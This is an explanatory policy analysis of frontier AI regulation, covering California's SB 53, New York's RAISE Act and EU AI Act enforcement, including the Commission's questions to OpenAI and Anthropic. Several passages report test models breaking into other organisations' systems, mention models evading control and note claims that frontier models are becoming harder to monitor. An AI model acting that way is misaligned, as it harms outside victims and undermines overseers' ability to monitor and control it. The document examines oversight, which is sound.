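The promise not to develop a dangerous model is more ambitious than the promise not to deploy one, and harder to apply. Companies assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", and it is difficult to know what a model can do until much of its training is over. By then the company has spent most of the money and has the weights on its servers. It is also unclear whether the promise would allow the company to keep using such a model internally, whereas the EU code explicitly covers internal use.

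All this leaves a company a lot of discretion, but a published threshold is still useful because employees, journalists and rival companies can compare the test results with what the company wrote beforehand. Without a threshold, the company can always describe the model it has just built as acceptable. The Seoul text helps by requiring that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. How much this constrains the company depends on how precisely it writes the threshold, and it has an obvious incentive to be vague.

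Unlike the similar rule in the EU code, the Seoul promise is not backed by a regulator or fines, but it also has no end date. Signatories that have not withdrawn are still committed to it in late 2026, and California law now makes parts of it binding on the largest developers.

### How California made safety frameworks binding

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It states that the major developers had already made it standard practice to publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

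SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can exceed the threshold after its main training run. The full set of duties applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates.

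A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful supervision, or a model evading control. Much of what the framework must cover is also in the Seoul commitments, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and outside assessors.

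When it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, the developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release itself. Every frontier developer has to include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer adds summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results
- how far third-party evaluators were involved
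- the other steps it took to follow its framework

The report can be part of a model card, which many developers already publish at launch. The developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must normally describe and justify the omissions.

California's SB 53 doesn't set a minimum testing period or require approval before release, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can just report that. But it is stricter than the EU code in one way, because developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment by the day they release a model, whereas signatories of the EU code publish summaries only where necessary.

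SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It does not contain the Seoul promise or require the developer to commit to any particular decision. But the law penalises a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so a company that copies its Seoul promise into the framework makes that promise a legal duty. If the company then released a model above its own threshold without the promised safeguards, California's attorney general could sue.

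The company could avoid this by changing the framework first. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so the public might learn of a looser threshold only after the launch. A court might hold the company to the version on its website at the time, but the text is unclear on this point. There is also a risk that developers will respond to the law by promising less. They could write "we will carefully consider" instead of "we will not release", so that a release would not in itself break the law.

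The penalties are small for large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum is 3%. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports, but the penalty clause does not cover them. A large developer would probably worry more about a lawsuit over a broken safety promise than about the fine.

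Two other duties could reveal problems before a model is released. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers also may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who report a serious danger to the authorities. A safety researcher who saw a company ignore its own threshold could therefore go to the attorney general before the model was released.

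### The ban that New York removed

New York came closer to a legal duty to withhold models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban would have let the state challenge a company's judgement that its model was safe enough to release, whereas the Seoul commitments allow release if the company sincerely makes that judgement.

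Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban and a requirement for annual independent audits. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

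A developer that meets California's requirements at release will largely meet New York's too. New York's amended text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the same transparency report by the time of release and a framework, which the developer must follow, on the same subjects. New York is stricter after release, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require developers to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

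New York also has a registration requirement that California lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a formality for a company preparing to launch a flagship model. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and need not describe the model or its risks. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

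New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state is still setting up enforcement. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the new oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, had just hired its first full-time employee. The office opened registration on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

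The office could make the rules more demanding, because it can issue regulations, including new reporting and publication requirements. Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". That would regulate how developers build models rather than what they report, so it might need new legislation.

### What Congress could change

Illinois has passed the same type of law, which takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes so quickly.

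Congress may override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. If it became law and covered SB 53, a California developer's framework could become a voluntary promise again for three years, unless federal rules replaced the state law.

A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would give the federal government a power that no state has. The negotiators want Washington to be able to block unsafe models, and they want AI companies to owe a duty of care (Stan, 2026). A company could then no longer settle whether to release a model by finding that it fell below the company's own threshold.

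## How do regulators ask developers about their plans?

Regulators probably learn most about unreleased models from informal talks and tests, both of which are voluntary for developers. In the EU, developers must also give notice that they are training a very large model, but they do not have to say when they will release it. The European Commission can fine developers that ignore its formal questions, the first of which it sent in August 2026. The questions it has described publicly are mostly about security, copyright and past incidents, and none is about release dates.

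The channels below run roughly from the least to the most formal.

| Channel | What officials want | When | May the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contact with the AI Office | Whatever the two sides agree to discuss | From training onwards | Yes |
| Taskforce of signatories | Views on how to apply the EU code | Not tied to any one model | Yes |
| UK and US testing agreements | Access to a new model | Before and after release | Yes |
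| Notice under the AI Act | Training compute and how the developer worked it out | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | No |
| Safety framework and Model Report | Risk tiers, forecasts, test results and six-month plans | Framework before release, report at release or up to three weeks later | Signatories may not; others must show compliance in another way |
| Request for information | Documents and answers | Mainly after release, since lawyers dispute how far the law reaches before it | No |
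| Evaluation by the Commission | Access to the model itself | When answers are insufficient or officials suspect a systemic risk | No |

### Informal contact during training

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* say that developers are "expected to informally collaborate" with the AI Office's technical staff. The guidelines are not binding, so a developer that does not collaborate breaks no rule. The contact can begin while a model is still in training, giving officials their earliest chance to ask what the model is for, how the developer plans to test it and when it might launch.

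In the earlier timetable, the AI Office receives no new information about the model between late February and its release on 6 September. In a single call in June, the company could tell the Office the planned launch month, the early test results and which outside evaluators it had hired. Officials would then have two or three months to raise objections while the company could still easily act on them.

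The developer also gains from such a call. If officials think its evidence on biological risk is thin, it is much better to find out in June, when there might be time for more tests, than after customers have started using the model. Keeping in touch may also spare a company some paperwork. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission left some developers out of its first formal requests in August 2026 because it had already been in very close dialogue with them.

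Through informal contact, regulators learn only what the developer chooses to share. The developer can be more open about a model that is doing well in tests than about one that is not. Being vague in conversation also carries less legal risk, because the AI Act's fines for incorrect or misleading information apply to answers to formal requests. Outsiders can't easily judge how useful these talks are, since neither side has to publish what it said.

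Formal documents leave a better record. Developers submit them through EU SEND, a platform that keeps them confidential and confirms that they are authentic. According to the European Commission, these documents include notices of models with systemic risk, requests to reassess a model's classification, incident reports, safety frameworks and Model Reports. Developers that haven't signed the code use the same platform to explain how they plan to comply with the law.

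For the first year, the AI Office supervised developers mainly through informal contact. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler calls the approach before August 2026 very cooperative. The firm he founded represents developers of general-purpose models in the EU and has an interest in good relations with the AI Office, but his description fits the Commission's promise to help signatories reach the market without delay.

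The talks continued after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. In September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was in close contact with both Anthropic and OpenAI (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Despite this contact, both companies had received binding questions a month later.

National regulators generally do not take part in these conversations. According to the European Commission, a national authority that needs a developer's technical documentation for its own work can ask the AI Office to request it. This saves developers from answering the same question in 27 countries, but adds to the AI Office's workload.

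### The taskforce of signatories

Companies that have signed the EU code have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the code coherently, according to the European Commission. The taskforce has its own rules of procedure and list of members.

The taskforce is a sensible place to settle what the code's vaguer phrases mean. For example, members could agree on how much better a new model may score before it no longer counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. A developer that knew this limit in advance could plan its tests around it and would be less likely to have to repeat them just before a launch.

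Regulators can't easily ask about launches in a joint meeting of developers, because each company would be revealing its plans to competitors. Companies that share release dates, or agree to move them, may also break competition law. Officials who want to know a company's schedule therefore have to speak to that company alone.

The taskforce's members may settle on a lenient reading of the code that suits all of them. The AI Office can resist this as chair, but if it accepts such a reading, it will find it harder to accuse a member of breaking the code later.

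### Von der Leyen's invitation to discuss pacing

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main AI developers to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

The phrase came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had urged developers four days earlier to improve their models more slowly. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. Von der Leyen argued that if the people developing the technology thought it was time to slow down, the EU should think so too.

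She didn't set a date or name the companies she would invite. Members of the European Parliament gave the idea a mixed reception, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe.

It is unclear whether the talks have taken place. EU leaders held their first AI summit in Dublin on 13 November, but this was a meeting of heads of government. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they heard from Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. A briefing from one European developer is much narrower than a discussion among the main developers about their plans.

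If the talks do happen, they will address the pace of releases, which the AI Office's other questions don't cover. Those questions concern the risks of particular models, and a developer can answer all of them well while releasing a more capable model every two months. The Commission has no obvious legal basis for asking a developer to slow down if each of its models meets the rules, so it would have to rely on persuasion.

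### Testing agreements with the UK and the US

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models, but they are not regulators. Developers give them access by agreement. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their public release. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

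The 2024 announcement covered access to models, research on how to evaluate them, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. It set no minimum testing period, so testers got whatever time the company's launch plans allowed. The EU code, by contrast, gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most tests. The American institute could not delay a launch if it needed longer, and a company could decline to hand over its next model. In June 2025, the US government renamed the institute and directed it towards national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while keeping the agreements voluntary.

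These agreements also give governments notice of upcoming releases, although that is not their main purpose. A developer that wants a government to test a model before launch has to say roughly when the model will be ready and when it hopes to release it. Officials in London and Washington may therefore hear about a launch weeks before the AI Office receives a Model Report, and they can try the model themselves.

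American state laws provide less warning. California and New York require transparency reports, but developers can wait until the day of release to publish them. Developers could mention an unreleased model in California's summaries of the risks from internal use, but they don't have to say whether or when they will release it.

The US government has also controlled access to a model much more bluntly, through a direct order. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, on national-security grounds, to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had already limited a preview of Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to about 200 organisations. Some early testers, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept their access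 to the preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was left without access.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September 2026, when the Commission confirmed that the agency had access. This was three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), and three months after it promised the access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The talks took five months in all, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The American order can explain only part of the wait, since the talks must have begun about two months before it.

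ENISA had less trouble getting access to OpenAI's models than to Anthropic's. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the agency had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. By the time ENISA could use Anthropic's Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which the agency still could not use.

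EU authorities got the model by asking, but only after its first users had it, and they still couldn't get the newest version. ENISA also has a different job from the AI Office. It helps governments and companies defend their computer systems, and it was testing how well Mythos finds weaknesses in software. The results may help the AI Office understand the model, but the tests didn't check whether Anthropic has followed the AI Act.

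The Commission has been able to demand access for its own evaluations since 2 August. Regnier instead credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for ENISA's access. A formal demand might have been faster, but it would have had legal problems, because it is debatable whether a company has placed a model on the EU market when it offers the model only to a short list of partners and its own government has barred foreigners from using it.

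### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler writes that the requests, titled "Simple request for information", were not easy to answer. The AI Office expected developers to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as having systemic risk, written their documentation, and appointed a representative in the EU. It also expected them to have signed the code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about their extra duties under Article 55.

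Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers about safety, including how they protect their models and the buildings that house them from theft by people or by an AI system. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission sent a second set of questions, on copyright, to more than 30 companies. It made these formal requests because the companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its earlier informal questions about copyright.

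A developer that receives a formal request must answer it. If it does not, the Commission can send another, and a company that still fails to respond risks a fine. Cornelißen points out that a company can also be fined for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model. Ignoring the first request might gain a company a few weeks, but it would lose considerable goodwill.

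These questions all concern what a developer does now. The answers could still affect a later release, for instance if a company learned that the AI Office considered its security too weak for its next model. But the Commission may demand only the information it needs to assess compliance, and it would have to explain why it needed a launch date. To learn about plans, the Commission depends on the forecasts in a signatory's safety framework, the six-month outlook in the Model Report, and whatever the company volunteers.

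### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In August the Commission did not say which companies had received its requests. By 12 October Virkkunen had confirmed in an interview that the Commission had sent binding questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

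Virkkunen also said competition might push companies to release products they had not tested enough. She suggested that developers' warnings about their own technology could be partly marketing, but said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

The AI Office relies on developers to describe the dangers of their models frankly. Under the EU code, a signatory may write that a model would be dangerous without safeguards and then explain why the safeguards make the risk acceptable. Treating the admission of danger as a reason to block the release is reasonable as a general rule, but it could make regulators' work harder because the next company will describe its risks in milder words.

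The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises reporting by Maximilian Henning on what it wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

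The last of these comes closer to asking about the future than any other question the Commission has published. A developer that expects its next model to be harder to monitor has to explain how it will keep the risks acceptable when one of its main safeguards gets weaker. The answer could determine whether the developer can justify releasing that model.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Until the Commission opens proceedings, neither company is accused of anything.

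### Can the Commission ask about models before release?

The planned investigations could decide how early in a model's life the Commission's formal powers apply. The incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act covered the incidents. One way around the exemption, according to Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

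The companies' best argument is that lawmakers wanted developers to be free to experiment, and that a model in a test environment is not on the market. If the Commission could investigate any failed test, developers might run fewer risky tests or keep worse records of them, either of which would make models less safe.

On the other hand, the Act clearly imposes some duties before release, such as giving notice of a large model, and Recital 97 supports this reading. Both companies also had other models on the EU market, for which they had to manage risks and keep their systems secure. It would be odd if a developer had to report an incident involving a released model but not one in which a more capable, unreleased model did the same damage to the same victim.

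The Commission has a stronger case when a test harmed somebody outside the company than when it went wrong without affecting anyone else, because an outside victim took no part in the experiment. The Court of Justice may have to draw the line. If it sides with the companies, officials who want to know about a model before its release will have little beyond the notice, the framework and informal contact.

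### Can 36 people check the answers?

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit by late September. The two figures may describe the same team. Both are under half of the 100 people that the chairs and vice-chairs of the EU code had wanted.

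A rough calculation shows what a team of this size can do. Suppose that two people spend 20 business days testing a model for each of the four compulsory risks. That comes to 160 working days per model. If 12 of the 36 did nothing else and each worked 220 days a year, they could test

12 × 220 / 160 = 16.5 models a year.

That would be enough to examine one flagship model from each of the five to 15 developers the drafters wrote the Safety and Security chapter for, but not every major update. The other 24 people would have to read the frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, and handle replies to formal requests. The limit is flexible because the Commission can also appoint independent experts. Still, the AI Office will have to choose which models to examine and rely on what developers say about the rest.

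How much a regulator can verify also depends on the subject. Officials can check the arithmetic in a notice of training compute in a few minutes, but they can't tell from the notice whether the company trained on 15 trillion tokens rather than 20 trillion. They can ask for a second estimate based on the company's hardware, so a company that wanted to mislead them would have to invent two sets of figures that agreed.

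Test results are harder to check. The samples in a Model Report help. After release, officials can also try the model as any customer can, but only with all its safeguards in place. To test the underlying model, they need special access and the staff and computing power to use it.

Officials can check a developer's plans only by waiting and, six months later, comparing what the company released with what it had said it would develop. This doesn't help with the first model a company leaves out, but a company that keeps omitting its most important launches from its forecasts will have trouble claiming the good faith it needs to submit a Model Report late.

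Internal use is the hardest to see from outside. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The whistleblower tool is the most promising for unreleased models, because employees may be the only people who know that a company is using a model more widely than it has told the regulator. In his September essay, Amodei proposed going further by having outside evaluators work inside developers' offices.

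The AI Office also follows the technology independently of any one company. On 16 November it gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum a review of developments covering model capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk. Such a review helps officials notice when a company's forecast looks implausibly modest, though they can't learn about a particular launch from it.

### Is enforcement too slow?

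Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said in the autumn of 2026 that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. He argued that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-moving technology. The New York Times interviewed more than 20 people and found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Uuk summarises both criticisms.

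Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. They wrote that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify those claims, including those about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market where necessary.

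"The AI Act is fully enforced," Regnier said for the Commission on 11 September, rejecting the charge that the law has no force. He told developers to get their practices in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules and has called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations, which could let the AI Office draw on other countries' testers.

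The Commission can fairly defend its speed. It sent its first requests three weeks after it gained the power to fine developers, and within about four months it was reportedly preparing to investigate two leading developers. A regulator needs time to collect evidence if its decisions are to survive in court, especially when the scope of the law is disputed.

"Fully enforced" is still an exaggeration, because in early December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. Four months is also a long time in this industry. ENISA waited about that long for a model, and a newer version came out before ENISA could start.

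The complaint about resources is much harder to answer. The Commission can threaten to recall a model, but it would have to show that the model is dangerous or that the developer broke the law. If the developer contested this, a few dozen officials would have to defend their findings against a company that knows far more about the model than they do. The Commission faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale with incident reports. Regnier said that these reports must be precise about the measures a developer plans to take and are "not just a tick-box". But he would not tell journalists when OpenAI had filed its report on an incident that became public in early September, so outsiders could not know whether the company had met its deadline.

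## Which developers and which models does the EU code reach?

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole EU code, including most of the leading Western developers. xAI has signed only one chapter, Meta has refused to sign, and the leading Chinese developers have not signed. All of these developers must obey the AI Act for the models they offer in the EU, whether or not they have signed the code. It is much less certain that the Act covers models that a developer does not release. In July 2026, an unreleased model played the largest part in a break-in at another company.

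### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 full signatories. Six of them compete to build the most capable models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 15 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

Most of these fifteen build smaller or more specialised models, such as Black Forest Labs' image generators, so the Safety and Security chapter probably requires little of them for now. A company with no systemic-risk model may still sign that chapter, but the European Commission expects it to specify which of its models the measures will cover. The code's effect on the riskiest releases depends mainly on the six large developers and xAI, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of that effect.

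| Developer | Position | How it shows compliance with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters | By following the code |
| xAI | Signed Safety and Security only | By following the code on safety, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Meta | Refused | By other means throughout |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Zhipu.ai | Not on the list | By other means, for any model offered in the EU |

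The Seoul pledge of 2024 had a wider geographical reach than the EU code. Of its 16 original signatories, eight have signed the whole EU code and xAI has signed part of it. The other seven are Meta, Inflection AI, Samsung, Naver, Zhipu.ai, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Some of them may have no objection to the code but have few European customers. The pledge was also easier to sign because no regulator will check whether signatories keep it.

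### What the critics objected to

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act.

Kaplan was right that the code is more demanding than the text of the Act. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, but its preamble allows them to do this internally, whereas signatories of the code must normally bring in independent evaluators. The Act also has no equivalent of the code's 20 business days for testing. But a general duty to "assess and mitigate" risks leaves developers guessing what will satisfy the regulator, so refusing the code probably increases the legal uncertainty that Kaplan complained about.

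Meta does not object to safety frameworks in general. It signed the Seoul pledge and publishes its own framework, whose second version covers models that only its staff can use.

xAI said when it signed that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. Its partial signature matters less for releases than it might seem, because the chapter it accepted is the one that governs whether and how a developer may release a dangerous model.

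Google signed the whole code, but with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned in July 2025 that the Act and the code could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe. He was worried about departures from existing copyright law, steps that would slow approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. He was also trying to persuade officials to apply the rules lightly. Mistral signed the code too, even though it had joined Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and other European companies in July 2025 in asking the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years.

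OpenAI has been more positive in public. Its head of policy for the region, Tom Duff Gordon, told Euronews (2026) that the company had worked closely with the Commission on the Act and its codes and would continue to.

The Chinese developers' absence is harder to interpret. Signing has no deadline, so a company missing from the list may not have decided against the code. A developer that mostly publishes free models and sells little in Europe would also gain less from an easier relationship with the AI Office. But the Commission has sent binding questions to several Chinese companies, so it considers them within its reach.

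### What signing gains

In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories simpler compliance, more predictable enforcement and less paperwork. Officials would check signatories against the code, so companies would know in advance what the checks covered. The Commission also expected signatories' openness about their measures to earn them more trust from the Commission and others.

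A developer that does not sign has to explain its own measures to the AI Office, for instance in a gap analysis. If Meta tested a new model only with its own staff, it would have to explain why this was as good as using independent evaluators, or why the Act did not require them. Meta would not know beforehand whether the AI Office would accept its argument.

Non-signatories can expect extra requests for information, which may also cover changes to a model after release. A company that updates its models every few weeks could spend a lot of time answering them.

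There is little evidence so far that signing reduces formal requests. Virkkunen told the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed everything and still received binding questions. The Commission spared some developers with which it had been in close dialogue, which suggests that a developer's conduct matters more than its signature. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had just broken into other organisations' systems, and officials would have had questions for both companies in any case.

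### Is the code really voluntary?

The code is voluntary in the narrow sense. A developer can decline to sign, sign only some chapters, or withdraw its signature at any time. If the AI Office updates the code, signatories decide again whether to accept the new version. The Commission cannot fine a company merely for refusing to sign, and Meta has gone well over a year without signing.

The duties behind the code are mandatory, and Meta has the same ones as Google. Refusing to sign only changes how a developer proves that it has met them. Companies are under some pressure to sign, because the regulator that offers the code as an easier way to prove compliance also decides how closely to examine those that refuse.

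The gap analysis adds to this pressure because it makes the code the standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it. But those companies do not have to match every measure. A non-signatory could test for 12 business days instead of 20 and argue that its automated tests were faster and just as thorough. This flexibility is most valuable where the code is stricter or more specific than the Act, which is also where Meta objected to it.

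Signing the code is voluntary, but it is misleading to call the whole system voluntary. A developer covered by the AI Act that doesn't sign must still meet its legal obligations in another way, and should expect more questions about how it does so.

### Open-weight models

Developers who publish their weights are also placing a model on the market, even if the download is free. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of how this can happen include public catalogues, hubs and repositories.

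The AI Act does make compliance easier for developers of smaller open models. According to the European Commission, they may be exempt from three duties:

- keeping technical documentation for the authorities
- giving documentation to companies that build on the model
- appointing a representative in the EU, if they are based elsewhere

Developers who qualify for the open-source exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must also let people use, modify and distribute the model freely, and the developer may not charge for it. Many models that people call open would not qualify. Meta's Llama licences, for example, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

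Models with systemic risk lose all three exemptions. A developer that wants to publish the weights of such a model has to assess its risks as thoroughly as one that sells access through its own servers. It is also harder for that developer to show that its safeguards are adequate, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards.

The Commission can have a model recalled, which The EU AI Act Newsletter describes as a measure for extreme cases, but this power loses most of its effect once the weights are public. If officials discovered three months after publication that an open model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the developer could delete the files from its own page and ask other websites to do the same. But thousands of people might already have copies, and any of them could upload the model again. The developer wouldn't know who they were and couldn't disable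 their copies. If the model were available only through the developer's servers, the developer could block the dangerous requests for every user the same day.

The Commission's rule on modifications leaves another gap. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, the limit would be 6 × 10^24. Stripping out a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it would not take on those duties. The limit is sensible for the many small firms that adapt open models for harmless purposes and could never afford a full risk assessment. But it leaves the original developer as the only one with these duties after it has lost control of the model. For open weights, nearly all the protection therefore has to come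 from the developer's decision about whether to publish them.

Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that the EU has little means of enforcing its rules on open models. In his view, developers declare their own compliance, regulators can't verify it, and developers based outside the EU can ignore the rules without serious consequences.

He wrote this in April, before the Commission could impose fines. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, has since told The Next Web that developers based in the US are still within the EU's reach. This should worry any company with European customers, but it would worry a laboratory with no sales, staff or assets in Europe much less, because the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from it.

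Verification is also easier in one respect than Cerqueira Da Costa suggests. The AI Office can download an open model and test what it can do, including with the safeguards removed, without asking anyone. It would still need the developer's cooperation to learn how the company trained the model or what tests it ran before release.

### Models that never leave the company

Some of the most capable models are available only to their developers' staff. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and the evaluation organisation METR found in early 2026 that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Both figures appear in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover most of this internal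 use, though he considers the question open.

On a quick reading, Article 2, which defines the Act's scope, seems to place no duties on a company for a general-purpose model it keeps to itself. The Act applies to developers that place such a model on the market. For an AI *system*, it applies when a developer either places it on the market or puts it into service, but Article 2 does not mention putting a *model* into service.

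Pistillo's main argument turns on the difference between a model and a system. A model is a set of weights. A system is the model together with whatever lets people use it and lets it act, such as an interface, tools and access to files. The argument has four steps:

1. Under Article 3, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union".
2. A developer that gives its engineers in Paris an internal coding assistant has therefore put a system into service.
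3. Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models then apply to the model inside the assistant, even though no customer has ever used it.

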